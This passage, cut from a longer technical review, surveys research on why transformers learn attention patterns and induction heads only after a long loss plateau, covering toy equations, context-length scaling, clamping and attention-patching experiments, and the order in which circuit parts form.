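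$$\frac{dW_Q}{dt} = c\,\alpha\alpha^\top W_K, \qquad \frac{dW_K}{dt} = c\,\alpha\alpha^\top W_Q,$$

where $\alpha$ is the direction in which the embeddings have grown. These are the two-factor equations again, and attention grows exponentially. The rate $c$ increases with the fourth power of the size that the embedding and output weights have reached, so the earlier learning determines how quickly attention can start.

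In a test with four tokens, the embedding and output matrices took on a simple rank-one structure while the query and key matrices still looked random. Then, between steps 350 and 550, attention to the most common token rose from every position, and the loss fell substantially. Later, attention from the rarer tokens to the most common one fell again (the "dilution" in the paper's title), and the embeddings began to distinguish more tokens.

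Chen, Lin and colleagues saw a similar rise and fall of attention to common tokens, such as "the", when they trained the same kind of model on Wikipedia articles and on simple stories. They followed only a few tokens in each dataset, so this is more an illustration than a measurement. The attention that forms also favours frequent tokens rather than matching repeated ones, and a model with a single layer cannot build an ordinary induction circuit. According to the analysis, attention can lag behind because its gradient depends on weights that can grow without it.

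### Do real models start small enough?

The long waits in the toy model come from small starting values, and ordinary networks don't begin with tiny weights. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025), which builds on the work on linear networks, says the exact solutions are for small random weights. A common alternative draws the entries of an $N \times N$ matrix with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt N$, so the matrix preserves the length of a typical vector. If its factors start near 1, the toy model has no plateau.

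However, a weight matrix can be large overall but small in the direction that a circuit needs. Two random directions in a space of 768 dimensions typically have a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{768}$, or 0.036. Three factors that start at 0.036 take about 27 units of time to reach one half, but the rise from 10% to 90% takes only 2. The calculation is crude, because a transformer's parts are matrices and the useless directions affect learning too, but it shows that a plateau doesn't require tiny weights.

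Saxe and colleagues found a related effect in linear networks with weights of the usual size. Learning took longer as they added layers, because multiplying many random matrices together leaves almost no signal in most directions and a lot in a few. When each initial matrix was orthogonal, and so preserved the length of every vector, the learning time stopped growing with depth. They describe the difference between random and orthogonal matrices as modest at around six layers, so this effect is unlikely to be the main cause of the wait in a two-layer transformer.

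The optimizer creates a separate difficulty. The toy model uses plain gradient descent, where a gradient a thousand times smaller moves a weight a thousand times less. Adam divides out most of that difference. If Adam moved all three factors by 0.0001 at every step, their product would take about 4,500 steps to reach 10% and another 5,000 to reach 90%, which is too gradual to count as a sudden rise.

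Yet Singh and colleagues used Adam and still saw a plateau. Noise is a likely reason. Adam divides by a gradient size that includes random variation between batches. When this variation is much larger than the useful signal, the average correction is again proportional to the signal, so weak signals lead to slow learning. If so, the plateau's length in a real transformer should depend on the initial weights and also on batch size and the variety of the data, two factors that the simple equations leave out.

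### What the clamping experiments establish

The product account explains both the wait and why the change is fast compared with the wait. It doesn't depend on the softmax, which fits Gopalani and Hu's result that a plateau and a sudden drop also occur with linear attention. The clamping experiments give the account causal support, because changing what the network has to learn changes the shape of the loss curve as predicted.

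A shorter wait would be weak evidence by itself, because almost any theory predicts that a task takes less time when a finished part is supplied. The change in the curve's shape, from a plateau and a drop to a smooth exponential fall, is more specific evidence. But Singh and colleagues judged the shapes from the curves, and in one of the two cases with a single part left to learn, the curve was only closer to exponential. They say only that the interaction of the subcircuits "may" explain the phase change.

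Their task also suits the account unusually well. Only the last prediction counts, and once the model has reached 50% it can improve further only by completing the circuit. In ordinary text, pairs of neighbouring words help to predict the next one, so a previous-token head can be useful, and therefore grow, before any induction head exists. In the toy model, having one of three factors already in place shortens the wait by about 95%, so how well the account applies to a language model depends partly on the order in which the parts form.

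Finally, the clamps that supply matching do more than provide one factor of a product. At the start of training, a head at the query position spreads its attention over five tokens, so the correct label supplies only about a fifth of its output. Forcing all its attention onto that label makes the signal for copying about five times as large and removes the other tokens' contributions. Either change could produce the smooth curve that follows. In a text of several hundred tokens, attention would be spread far more thinly.

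## Why near-uniform attention learns slowly at first

A second explanation for the wait is based on context length. Early in training, a head spreads its attention almost evenly, so if $T$ tokens are available, the one it needs gets a weight of about $1/T$. The head's output barely depends on that token, and the gradient that would train the model to use it is correspondingly weak. Zucchet and colleagues expressed this argument as two equations that predict the length of the wait. Experiments on small transformers and on Pythia support the idea that attention holds learning back, but they give less evidence about why attention changes when it does.

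### A task with one relevant token

In Zucchet and colleagues' task, the input is a sequence of $T$ random vectors, each with $d$ entries of variance $1/d$. The correct output is $W^*x_T$, where $x_T$ is the last vector and $W^*$ is a fixed matrix. The model is a stripped-down attention layer:

$$y = W\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{softmax}(a)_t\,x_t .$$

The model has to learn to attend only to the last position and to apply the right matrix. The attention scores $a$ are plain adjustable numbers, one per position, so the model doesn't have to compare queries with keys. All scores start equal and $W$ starts at zero. The loss is half the squared error, which is 0.5 on average at the start.

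Under these conditions, the irrelevant tokens always share the same score, and $W$ grows only in the direction of $W^*$. Two numbers therefore describe the whole model. The first, $w$, is the size of $W$ in the correct direction, and it has to grow from 0 to about $\sqrt d$. The other, $\Delta a$, is the relevant token's score minus the score of any other token. It determines the attention $\alpha$ on the relevant token:

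$$\alpha = \frac{1}{1+(T-1)e^{-\Delta a}} .$$

Two quantities drive learning. One comes from the relevant token and the other from all the irrelevant ones:

$$g_{\text{rel}} = \frac{\sqrt d-\alpha w}{d}, \qquad g_{\text{irr}} = \frac{(1-\alpha)\,w}{d\,(T-1)} .$$

Gradient descent with very small steps then gives

$$\dot w = \alpha\,g_{\text{rel}}-(1-\alpha)\,g_{\text{irr}},$$

$$\dot{\Delta a} = \alpha(1-\alpha)\,w\,\bigl(g_{\text{rel}}+g_{\text{irr}}\bigr).$$

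At the start, $\alpha=1/T$ makes both rates small. The rate for $\Delta a$ is exactly zero, because shifting attention can't change the output while $W$ is zero, so $w$ has to grow first. Once it has grown a little, attending to the right token lowers the loss, and $\Delta a$ starts to rise. More attention on that token then strengthens the gradient on $w$. This is the feedback loop of the two-factor product model, with a softmax between one factor and the output.

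The softmax slows the start further. Its derivative, the factor $\alpha(1-\alpha)$, is also about $1/T$ under uniform attention, so a small increase in the score hardly changes the attention weight. *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* (2026) analyses the same kind of model, a matrix multiplied by the softmax of adjustable scores, and also finds that this derivative is central to how the scores move.

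The table shows a numerical solution of the two equations for $T=512$ and $d=64$, where $w$ has to reach about 8. Time is again the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate.

| Time | $w$ | $\Delta a$ | Attention on the relevant token | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2% | 0.500 |
| 2,000 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2% | 0.500 |
| 4,000 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.4% | 0.499 |
| 5,000 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.3% | 0.497 |
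| 5,500 | 8.1 | 9.4 | 96% | under 0.01 |

Attention takes more than 5,000 units of time to reach 10%, then only about 80 more to reach 90%. By time 5,000, $w$ is almost a quarter of the way to its target, but the loss has fallen by less than 1%.

### How long the wait lasts

To estimate the length of the wait, Zucchet and colleagues kept only the terms that matter near the starting point. With $\lambda = 1/(\sqrt d\,T)$, the equations become

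$$\dot w = \lambda(1+\Delta a), \qquad \dot{\Delta a} = \lambda w,$$

and their solution is $w=\sinh(\lambda t)$ and $\Delta a=\cosh(\lambda t)-1$. The time for the loss to fall by a fraction $\varepsilon$ is then about

$$t_\varepsilon = \frac{\sqrt d\,T}{2}\,\ln\!\left(2\varepsilon\sqrt d\,T\right).$$

The basic timescale is $\sqrt d$ times $T$, which is $8\times512=4{,}096$ in the example. For an 80% fall in the loss, the formula gives about 18,000, far longer than the 5,300 or so given by the full equations. The formula overestimates the time because it assumes that attention rises in proportion to $\Delta a$, whereas in the actual model each extra unit of $\Delta a$ multiplies a small attention weight by about 2.7.

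Keeping that exponential gives a better estimate. While $\alpha$ is small, and if the irrelevant tokens' terms are ignored, the full equations reduce to $\dot w=\alpha/\sqrt d$ and $\dot{\Delta a}=\alpha w/\sqrt d$, with $\alpha\approx e^{\Delta a}/T$. Dividing one rate by the other gives $\Delta a=w^2/2$, so

$$\dot w = \frac{e^{w^2/2}}{\sqrt d\,T}, \qquad t_{\text{wait}} \approx \sqrt d\,T\int_0^\infty e^{-w^2/2}\,dw \approx 1.25\,\sqrt d\,T .$$

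For the example this is about 5,100. The logarithm has disappeared, which also fits the simulations better. Zucchet and colleagues measured the time for the loss to fall by 80% across many settings and fitted

$$T_{\text{plateau}} = 1.51\;T^{0.99}\,d^{0.49}$$

when the relevant token appears once. This gives about 5,600 for 512 tokens and 11,100 for 1,024. Doubling the context therefore nearly doubles the wait. The rise itself takes about as long as before, because $T$ drops out of the main terms once $\alpha$ is large, so a longer context makes the change look more sudden.

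The same equations show what would happen if one part of the model were correct from the start. With all attention fixed on the right token, the loss falls smoothly and is down 80% by time 52. With the right output matrix but attention that starts uniform, the same drop takes until about time 530, and most of that time is still a plateau. In the simple two-factor product, supplying either factor removes the plateau, but here only supplying the attention does, because a uniform softmax has a small derivative even when the rest of the model is perfect.

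The derivation assumes gradient descent without noise and an output matrix that starts at zero. Zucchet and colleagues relaxed both assumptions in a simulation with 256 tokens, random initial weights and small batches of data. The two equations still described five runs with different seeds quite accurately.

### The same task in a transformer

Zucchet and colleagues then trained a transformer with two layers of four heads each, using Adam. The relevant token's position now changed from one sequence to the next, and an extra input feature marked it. The loss again stayed flat and dropped sharply, but the plateau followed a different law:

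$$T_{\text{plateau}} = 0.76\;T^{0.80}\,d^{1.29}.$$

| Change to the task | Wait in the toy model | Wait in the transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as many tokens | 2.0 times as long | 1.7 times as long |
| Twice as many dimensions | 1.4 times as long | 2.4 times as long |

The optimizer accounts for much of the difference. In a one-layer transformer, plain stochastic gradient descent gave an exponent of 1.07 for $T$, close to the toy model's, while Adam gave 0.57. Adam was also almost 100 times faster on the hardest versions of the task. Both results would be expected if Adam partly compensates for weak gradients. The exponent for $d$ stayed well above the toy model's with either optimizer.

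The wait also depends on how the model can find the relevant token. When the token's position was the same throughout training, the exponent for $T$ fell to about 0.3, so doubling the context lengthened the wait by only about 23%. The $1/T$ argument correctly predicts that longer contexts delay learning, but it doesn't predict by how much in a real transformer.

An induction head needs two sparse attention patterns, one in each of two layers. To test this case, Zucchet and colleagues gave a transformer a list of key–value pairs, followed by one of the keys, and trained it to return that key's value. Both patterns formed together and there was a single sharp change. The time until accuracy reached 5% followed

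$$T_{\text{plateau}} = 0.55\;N_{\text{tokens}}^{0.79}\,N_{\text{pairs}}^{2.25},$$

where $N_{\text{tokens}}$ is the size of the vocabulary and $N_{\text{pairs}}$ is the number of pairs. Twice as many pairs means nearly five times as long a wait. The researchers suggest that the exponent is so high because each layer's pattern makes its own contribution to it. That would combine the two accounts, since each pattern would start with a weak signal and also depend on the other. They did not test this explanation directly.

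Zucchet and colleagues' toy model has only one attention pattern to learn. Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion (2026), in *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*, studied a task that needs several. The next token depended on three groups of earlier positions, some more than others. All three heads started with uniform attention and first shifted to the most influential group. Two of them later moved, one after the other, to the remaining groups.

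At each stage, the model's predictions came close to those of a model given only the groups learned so far. Yüksel and colleagues infer that each attention pattern develops during training together with the output weights that use it, as the feedback loop requires. In a simplified version of the network, smaller initial attention weights slowed learning. When those weights started at exactly zero, the heads stayed identical and learned only the first pattern.

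### Why repetition shortens the wait

If weak attention causes the plateau, giving the relevant token more weight at the start should shorten it. Zucchet and colleagues tested this by placing $B$ copies of the token in each sequence. Uniform attention then gives the copies a total weight of $B/T$, and the theory predicts a plateau proportional to $\sqrt d\,T/B$. In the toy model, the fitted exponent for $B$ was −0.99, close to the predicted −1. In the two-layer transformer it was −0.80, so using two copies instead of one shortened the plateau by about 43%.

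Repetition across training examples also helps, for a different reason. With probability $p$, the researchers replaced the relevant token by the same special vector. This leaves the initial attention unchanged, but the part of the output matrix that handles the special vector gets a stronger signal and learns sooner. Attention can then start to move, which helps the model learn the rest of the matrix. According to the theory, the wait is proportional to

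$$\frac{\sqrt d\,T}{\sqrt{p^2d+(1-p)^2}} .$$

With $d=64$, using the special vector in a quarter of the examples divides the wait by 2.1, and using it in half of them divides the wait by 4. The toy model escaped the plateau earlier even on test data in which the special vector never appeared, so the gain wasn't limited to recognising that vector. This kind of repetition also shortened the wait in the transformer, although no power law fitted the results well.

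In the task with key–value pairs, repetition within the context made the ability appear up to four times as fast, and repetition across examples up to twice as fast. Both kinds of repetition can also teach the wrong rule. For example, if a key appears several times in a list, the model can succeed by returning the most frequent value, but this fails when every pair appears only once. In the toy model, repetition across examples also slows later learning because the model rarely trains on the other vectors.

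### Changing attention during training

Gopalani and Hu studied the same question by intervening in training. They also tracked the model's outputs during the plateau in their sliding-sum task, where attention had already begun to improve. Over roughly the first 50 steps, the share of outputs that equalled the next output rose to about 0.8, meaning that the model mostly repeated one token. Its internal vectors at different positions also became nearly parallel, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.95. They call these effects repetition bias and representation collapse.

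Neither the repetitive outputs nor the parallel internal vectors were present at initialization. During training, the vectors became parallel just after the attention layer but not before it, and they also grew much longer there. This suggests the layer was adding almost the same large vector at every position. Before the loss dropped, the outputs and internal vectors became more varied again as attention became more selective.

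Large language models go through a similar stage. In four Pythia models ranging from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the similarity rose from 0.4–0.65 at initialization to above 0.9 within a few steps. In OLMo-2, a 7-billion-parameter model, it fell from 0.93 at step 150 to 0.43 at step 600. The collapse therefore also occurs outside toy tasks, but these measurements don't link it to induction heads or any other specific circuit.

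To test whether attention controls the length of the plateau, Gopalani and Hu multiplied the attention on the correct positions by a constant during training. Multiplying by 10 from the start made the model converge faster, and the similarity peaked at only about 0.6. Multiplying by 0.5 or 0.2 kept the model in its repetitive state for longer.

They also retrained the model with some parts fixed at their final values. When the embeddings and the query and key weights were all fixed, the remaining parts learned without a significant plateau. Fixing only the MLP or only the embeddings did not remove the plateau. In the toy equations, too, only correct attention removes the plateau.

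Gopalani, Lubana and Hu (2024), in *Abrupt Learning in Transformers*, found a similar pattern in a BERT model that fills in missing entries of a matrix. When they retrained one type of component and fixed all the others at their final values, the MLPs and token embeddings learned without a plateau, but the attention layers still went through a plateau followed by a sudden drop in loss. The positional embeddings had the longest plateau, so the attention weights were not the only source of the delay in this task.

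The softmax can't be the only cause of slow attention learning, since Gopalani and Hu's linear-attention model also had a plateau, though a shorter one than a softmax version had. The linear model still computes attention scores from the product of query and key matrices, and that product could cause the plateau. Gopalani and Hu leave open why attention is slow to learn.

### Moving attention patterns to an earlier checkpoint

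The best evidence from language models trained on ordinary text comes from Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*. They used Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds per size. They dated each ability to the first saved checkpoint at which the correct token was the model's most likely prediction.

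In one task, the prompt contained a string of numbers and then the same string without its last number, which the model had to supply. All ten runs at 160 and at 410 million parameters learned to do this. Some of the smaller models never did. Among the runs that succeeded, the ability appeared at widely different times for different seeds, though earlier on average in larger models. Baherwani and colleagues found the same trends in three other tasks:

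- completing a word that had appeared earlier in the text;
- continuing a numbered list;
- working out which of two people in a sentence received something.

In the plotted runs, the correct token's probability stayed low and then rose sharply between one checkpoint and the next. Pythia's training run lasts 143,000 steps, with checkpoints every 1,000 steps after the first 1,000. The rise was therefore fast compared with the whole run, but its exact speed is unknown because no checkpoints were saved during it.

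To find out what had changed, the researchers ran the same prompt through the first successful checkpoint and the one before it. They inserted the later model's attention patterns into the earlier model, one head at a time, leaving the earlier model's weights unchanged. They then chose the 16 heads whose patterns most increased the probability of the correct token and inserted all 16 patterns together. With these patterns, the earlier model recovered most of the later model's performance. On the repeated numbers, two of the heads had changed from roughly uniform attention to attending as in an induction circuit, one to the previous token and the other to the token to copy.

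The earlier checkpoint's value and output matrices and its MLPs could therefore already turn the right attention patterns into the right answer, so attention was the bottleneck. The toy model predicts this order, because its output weights start to grow before attention does.

Patching does not show why the attention patterns changed in that interval. The output weights might only just have become strong enough to give attention a useful gradient. Attention might also have been improving for a long time, too slowly to notice, or it might have been unable to improve until an earlier layer supplied the right information. All three would produce the same patching result one checkpoint before the ability appears.

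In the toy model, the effect of moving all the attention to the correct token also depends on the checkpoint. At time 5,000, this change immediately lowers the loss from 0.497 to 0.29. At time 1,000, it lowers the loss only to 0.47, because the output weights are still too small to use the information.

Gopalani and colleagues obtained such a negative result in their matrix task. They put the final query, key and value weights into the model at step 4,000, about 11,000 steps before the sudden drop. The error on missing entries stayed at 0.22, compared with 0.013 in the finished model, so attention was not the only part the model still had to learn. This test is less direct than that of Baherwani and colleagues because Gopalani and colleagues moved weights rather than attention patterns, and the final weights may not produce the final patterns when the rest of the model is different.

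The Pythia experiment provides only limited evidence about induction heads in general. The researchers chose the 16 heads by their effect on the same prompt that they then used to measure recovery, which tends to overstate how important those heads are. When they repeated the selection on different copying prompts in the 410-million-parameter models, the sets of heads for two prompts overlapped by 23% on average, compared with about 5% by chance, so the heads are only partly shared between prompts.

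To avoid counting attention sinks, they also left out every head whose attention to the first token increased throughout the prompt. This could in principle exclude an induction head that is becoming a sink on other text.

Not every head started from uniform attention. In the task with two people, a head at the end of the sentence first put much of its weight on "John", the wrong name, and later moved most of it to "Mary". Attention was still the bottleneck, but the $1/T$ argument does not directly describe a head that has to unlearn a wrong pattern.

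### Longer contexts and harder patterns

Ordinary text has no single correct attention pattern, so Baherwani and colleagues used two artificial tasks where the correct pattern is known. In the first, the model receives 16 random bits and must output 16 more, each of which is the parity of three particular input bits. A one-layer transformer learned this in a series of jumps. In one jump, between steps 2,500 and 3,000, the loss on a single output bit fell and two heads moved together from nearly uniform attention to the three relevant bits. With different random seeds, the model learned the output bits in a different order and at different times.

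Adding a constant to the attention scores at the correct positions let the model learn the whole task smoothly and almost at once. With this change, it learned even a version with eight relevant bits per output in under 1,000 steps, whereas the ordinary model made almost no progress on that version in 10,000.

The hardest tasks were those where about half of the bits were relevant, and with 32 input bits the model could learn little except the cases where one bit or all of them mattered. This doesn't fit a simple version of the $1/T$ argument. If only the initial attention on the relevant tokens mattered, tasks with fewer relevant bits would be harder. Parity may explain the difference, because there are 16 ways to choose one bit out of 16 but 12,870 ways to choose eight, and a partly correct choice hardly helps, as in Barak and colleagues' parity puzzle. This task measures how hard it is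 to identify the right set of tokens as well as how thinly attention is spread.

The other task separates these effects better. Each example is a series of rows of coloured cells, and each cell's colour depends on three neighbouring cells in the row above. The model has to work out from the earlier rows which of 256 colouring rules applies. The relevant pattern is always three cells wide, however long the rows are. As Baherwani and colleagues lengthened the rows from 4 to 256 cells, the plateau grew longer and the drop more abrupt. With 512 cells, the model made no progress in 10,000 steps.

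When the researchers biased attention towards the correct window, the plateau lasted only about 100 steps at every row length. Changing the number of rules or colours mostly had no effect on the plateau, except where the task became too hard to learn. These results are good evidence that a longer context delays learning by making the right attention pattern harder to find. However, the researchers kept the number of tokens per batch fixed, so batches of longer rows contained fewer examples, which may have added to the delay.

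More attention heads reduced the final loss in both tasks. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each head searches for the correct pattern independently, so a model with more heads is more likely to find it. This could help explain why the larger Pythia models gained abilities earlier, though those models also differ in depth and width. The correct patterns in both artificial tasks depend on position. Baherwani and colleagues caution that patterns based on the content of tokens, which induction heads need, may behave differently.

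They also trained an MLP-Mixer, which replaces attention with learned weights that mix positions in the same way whatever the tokens are. It learned the parity task about ten times as fast as the transformer, but did worse on the coloured cells. Both architectures saw sequences of the same length, so context length alone can't explain why the transformer was slow on the parity task. Part of the delay must come from how the transformer computes attention, with queries, keys and a softmax.

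## The order in which the parts of the circuit are learned

In an ordinary training run, the model has to learn every part of the induction circuit from scratch. Both attention layers start out nearly uniform and the output weights are untrained, so each part can learn only from the weak signal that passes through the others. Several researchers have reduced this process to a few equations. When they let every part train at once, the output weights usually start learning first, then matching, then attention to the previous token, which is the reverse of the order in which the finished circuit uses them.

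### From thousands of weights to three

In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues trained a small transformer on $N$ pairs of an item and a label, followed by a repeat of one item, whose label the model has to output. Items and labels are random vectors, so there is nothing to memorise. Each item also carries a random position vector, and its label carries the same vector with the two halves swapped, so the first layer can find each label's item by learning this swap.

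The model has two attention layers with one head each, followed by a linear output layer, and it learns from the squared error on the final prediction. A single matrix replaces the query and key matrices in each layer, and there are no value matrices. Each layer appends its output to the residual stream instead of adding it, so different pieces of information can't interfere.

For vectors of length $D$ the model has $28D^2$ weights, or 7,168 when $D$ is 16. Muşat and colleagues prove that 19 numbers are enough to describe all of them throughout training, whatever $D$ and $N$ are. The proof needs three assumptions:

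- All weights start at zero.
- Every step uses the average gradient over the whole data distribution (the population loss), so there is no noise from batches.
- The data distribution stays the same if one rotates all the items and labels together, or all the position vectors.

Because rotating the data leaves its distribution unchanged, the average gradient can't have a preferred direction. The only matrices that every rotation leaves unchanged are multiples of the identity, so each block of the weight matrices that links items or labels with one another reduces to a single number. A block that links position vectors needs two numbers, because the swap is also allowed. A block that links content with position must be zero.

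When the researchers trained the model with ordinary batches, the weights had this structure, and three of the 19 numbers grew much larger than the rest:

- $\alpha$ sets how strongly each label attends to the item before it.
- $\beta$ sets how strongly the query item attends to a label that has picked up a matching item.
- $\gamma$ sets how strongly the output copies what the second layer retrieves.

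These are the three subcircuits that Singh and colleagues separated by clamping. Training only these three numbers gave almost the same loss curve, with a slightly earlier drop, so the other 16 numbers don't help the circuit form.

### How long each part takes

To work out the timing, Muşat and colleagues let only $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ train, in continuous time and from zero. They also assume that all the input vectors are perpendicular and have length 1, that no position attends to itself, and that the query always repeats the last item. Write $a_1$ for the attention that the last label gives to its item, and $a_2$ for the attention that the query gives to that label. Then

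$$a_1 = \frac{e^\alpha}{e^\alpha+2N-2}, \qquad s = e^{\beta a_1}, \qquad a_2 = \frac{s}{s+2N-1},$$

$$L = (1-\gamma a_2)^2 + \frac{\gamma^2(2N-1)}{(s+2N-1)^2}.$$

The first term of the loss measures how much of the correct label is missing from the output, and the second measures how much of everything else is in it.

They prove that, for large $N$, $\gamma$ passes one half first, after a time proportional to $N$. Then $\beta$ passes it, and finally $\alpha$, both after times of order $N^2$.

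The output weight $\gamma$ can start growing immediately. With uniform attention, the second layer returns the average of all $2N$ items and labels. One of these is the correct label, so copying a little of the average is better than outputting nothing. While attention stays uniform, the equations reduce to $\dot\gamma = (1-\gamma)/N$, and $\gamma$ reaches one half at time $t \approx 0.69N$.

Matching depends on two weak signals. Even an untrained first layer gives the last label a small share of its own item, about $1/(2N)$, and the query in turn gives that label about $1/(2N)$ of its attention. The gradient on $\beta$ contains the product of the two, so while $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are small,

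$$\dot\beta \approx \frac{\gamma\,e^\alpha}{2N^2}.$$

Attention to the previous token learns last because it depends on matching:

$$\dot\alpha = \beta\,(1-a_1)\,\dot\beta .$$

If $\beta$ is zero, the query isn't matched against anything, so which item a label has picked up has no effect. Early on, $1-a_1$ is close to 1, so $\alpha\approx\beta^2/2$. Once $\gamma$ has settled near 1, this gives $\dot\beta\approx e^{\beta^2/2}/(2N^2)$. The toy model of uniform attention led to the same equation, with $\sqrt d\,T$ in place of $2N^2$. The wait here is therefore about $1.25\times2N^2$, or $2.5N^2$. The table gives approximate times from the full equations.

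| Event | 100 pairs | 200 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| $\gamma$ reaches one half | 70 | 140 |
| $\beta$ reaches one half | 9,700 | 39,000 |
| $\alpha$ reaches one half | 17,000 | 69,000 |
| The loss drops sharply | 25,000 | 100,000 |

One half is an arbitrary threshold. With 100 pairs, when $\alpha$ passes it, the last label still gives its item less than 1% of its attention, and the loss is still about 0.995. Both attention patterns sharpen much later, in a burst during which the loss falls from 0.9 to 0.1 in well under 100 units of time. The first layer's pattern sharpens earlier in that burst, and $a_2$ is only about 3% when $a_1$ reaches one half. Matching therefore appears to come first when the order is judged by $\beta$ and $\alpha$, but the previous-token pattern appears first when it is judged by attention patterns.

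The wait grows quadratically with context length because two uniform attention patterns each weaken the signal. When a model has only one pattern to learn, the wait grows linearly. Muşat and colleagues confirmed the quadratic growth in simulations. In the full transformer that Zucchet and colleagues trained to look up values in a list, the measured exponent for the number of pairs was 2.25, close to the quadratic value of 2.

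Two of the simplifications matter for real models. If the query could repeat an earlier item, every later position would also contain some of that item, and the correct label would stand out less. The model also uses one matrix in place of separate query and key matrices, so attention scores can start to grow from zero. With separate matrices, each could grow only if the other were nonzero, which would add the kind of delay that the product account describes.

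### Three nested steps and a cliff

Reddy (2024) had earlier found a similar sequence in a classification task, reported in *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning*. The model was given eight items, each with one of 32 possible labels, and then a target item from the same class as one of them. In the experiments on timing, most sequences used new classes with randomly assigned labels, so the model had to get the target's label from the context. The model had two attention layers with one head each and a three-layer classifier on top, and it was trained with plain gradient descent on small batches.

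Accuracy on new classes rose slowly at first and then jumped to nearly 100%. During the slow phase, the network learned to choose one of the eight labels in the context at random, which raised accuracy from 1 in 32 to 1 in 8. The target also began to attend to labels in general. Attention to the previous token and attention to the correct label appeared together, only at the jump. All six seeds followed this sequence.

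To find out what is necessary for the jump, Reddy replaced the attention layers with a few adjustable parameters and kept the classifier. The jump still happened when the target could not attend more to labels than to items, so the jump does not require that preference.

A second, simpler model replaces the classifier with a number too. With $C$ possible labels, and with the parameters renamed to match those above, its loss is

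$$L = \ln\!\left(1+(N-1)e^{-z}+(C-N)e^{-z'}\right),$$

$$z=\frac{e^{y}-1}{e^{y}+2N}\,\gamma, \qquad z'=\frac{e^{y}}{e^{y}+2N}\,\gamma, \qquad y=\beta\,\frac{e^{\alpha}}{e^{\alpha}+N}.$$

Here $z$ is the correct label's lead over the other labels in the context, and $z'$ is its lead over labels that don't appear there. The three parameters enter the loss through nested functions, so a change in $\alpha$ acts through the first layer's softmax, then the second layer's, then the softmax that produces the prediction. According to Reddy, this nesting creates a cliff in the loss surface, with a shallow slope at the top.

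If all three numbers start at zero, only $\gamma$ has a gradient, equal to $(C-N)/\bigl(C(2N+1)\bigr)$, or 0.044 with $N=8$ pairs and $C=32$ labels. $\gamma$ grows because labels in the context are more likely to be right than absent ones. It takes a while to have much effect, since under uniform attention it has to reach 17 to give the context labels a lead of just 1. As $\gamma$ grows, the gradients on $\beta$ and $\alpha$ get stronger, until $\beta$ and $\alpha$ grow rapidly and the loss falls.

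To test this account, Reddy set the number of possible labels equal to the number in the context. With no absent labels to rule out, the gradient on $\gamma$ vanishes at the start, and the origin becomes a saddle point. Only two of six runs of the reduced network learned to use the context, and the other four settled slowly on a worse solution. The full network also became unreliable. The easy first stage, which Reddy calls an intrinsic curriculum, therefore seems to help the circuit form.

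Language models may not need this stage. Many use the same vectors to read tokens in and to predict them, and Reddy notes that this could align the output with the labels from the start.

Muşat and colleagues match their three numbers to the ones in this second model as follows.

| Role | Symbol in Muşat and colleagues | Symbol in Reddy |
|---|---|---|
| A label attends to the item before it | $\alpha_3$ | $\beta_1$ |
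| The query attends to the matching label | $\beta_2$ | $\alpha$ |
| The output uses the retrieved label | $\gamma_3$ | $\xi$ |

Reddy wrote the attention scores down directly, guided by experiments, whereas Muşat and colleagues derived theirs from gradient descent on a transformer. The loss functions also differ, which affects how the output weight $\gamma$ changes during the wait. With squared error, $\gamma$ settles near 1 and stays there while attention slowly improves. In Reddy's model, $\gamma$ keeps growing, and its slow growth accounts for a large part of the wait.

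### When a simpler solution comes first

*The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (Edelman et al., 2024) trained transformers on Markov chains, random sequences where the probabilities for the next token depend only on the current one. Each training sequence has its own randomly chosen probabilities, so the model has to estimate them from the context.

Suppose the tokens are *a* and *b* and the sequence so far is *a a a b b b b b a*. A model that ignores the context gives *b* a probability of 0.5. Counting single tokens gives 5/9, or 0.56, because five of the nine tokens are *b*. But only one of the three earlier *a*s had a *b* after it. The best estimate from pairs adds one imaginary observation of each outcome, which gives $(1+1)/(3+2)=0.4$.

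A two-layer transformer without MLPs used these three strategies in that order. Its loss fell quickly to the level achieved by predicting from single-token counts, improved only slightly for a long time, and then dropped again as the model switched to counting pairs. By the end, the first layer attended to the previous token, and the second layer attended to every token that had followed an earlier copy of the current one. The loss of a one-layer model never dropped a second time. When the next token depended on the previous two, a model with three heads per layer went through four stages.

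Edelman and colleagues conclude in their abstract that the simpler solution, which the transformers use during the long middle stage, "may delay" the better one. The abstract of the workshop version of *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* omits the "may". When the researchers changed the chains so that single-token counts carried no information, the transformers learned much faster and had no long plateau, even when tested on the original chains.

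They also analysed a simplified model with one set of weights for how far back the first layer looks and one matrix for matching in the second layer. After the first gradient step, the matching matrix already favours equal tokens by about four to one, but the first layer's weights favour the current token, which doesn't help find pairs. The weight for one token back becomes the largest only at the second step. While matching is weak, the gradient pushes the first layer towards the current token, because looking there without matching in the second layer is exactly the single-token solution.

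This is a plausible mechanism for the delay, but the simplified model spends little or no time at the single-token solution, so it doesn't reproduce the plateau it is meant to explain. Edelman and colleagues also say the evidence that the second layer learns first is less clear in real transformers than in the simplified model.

### Proofs that train one layer at a time

Proving that gradient descent finds the circuit is easier if the layers are trained one at a time. In *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent*, Nichani, Damian and Lee (2024) train the first attention layer, then the second, and keep the output weights fixed. In their task, each token depends on at most one earlier token, its parent, and the pattern of parents is the same in every sequence. A Markov chain is the case where the parent is always the previous token.

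They show that the gradient on a first-layer attention score is greatest for the current token's parent. The signal in this gradient measures how much information the two tokens share, and a token further back can't share more information with the current token than the parent does. The first layer therefore learns to attend to the parent, and the second layer then learns to match.

For a chain with two kinds of token, their formula gives simple numbers. Let $\lambda$ be the probability that the first kind repeats plus the probability that the second kind repeats, minus 1. It is positive if tokens tend to repeat and negative if they tend to alternate. The signal for looking back $m$ tokens is then the average of $\lambda^{m+1}$ over the training chains. With all repeat probabilities equally likely, this gives:

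| Tokens back | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
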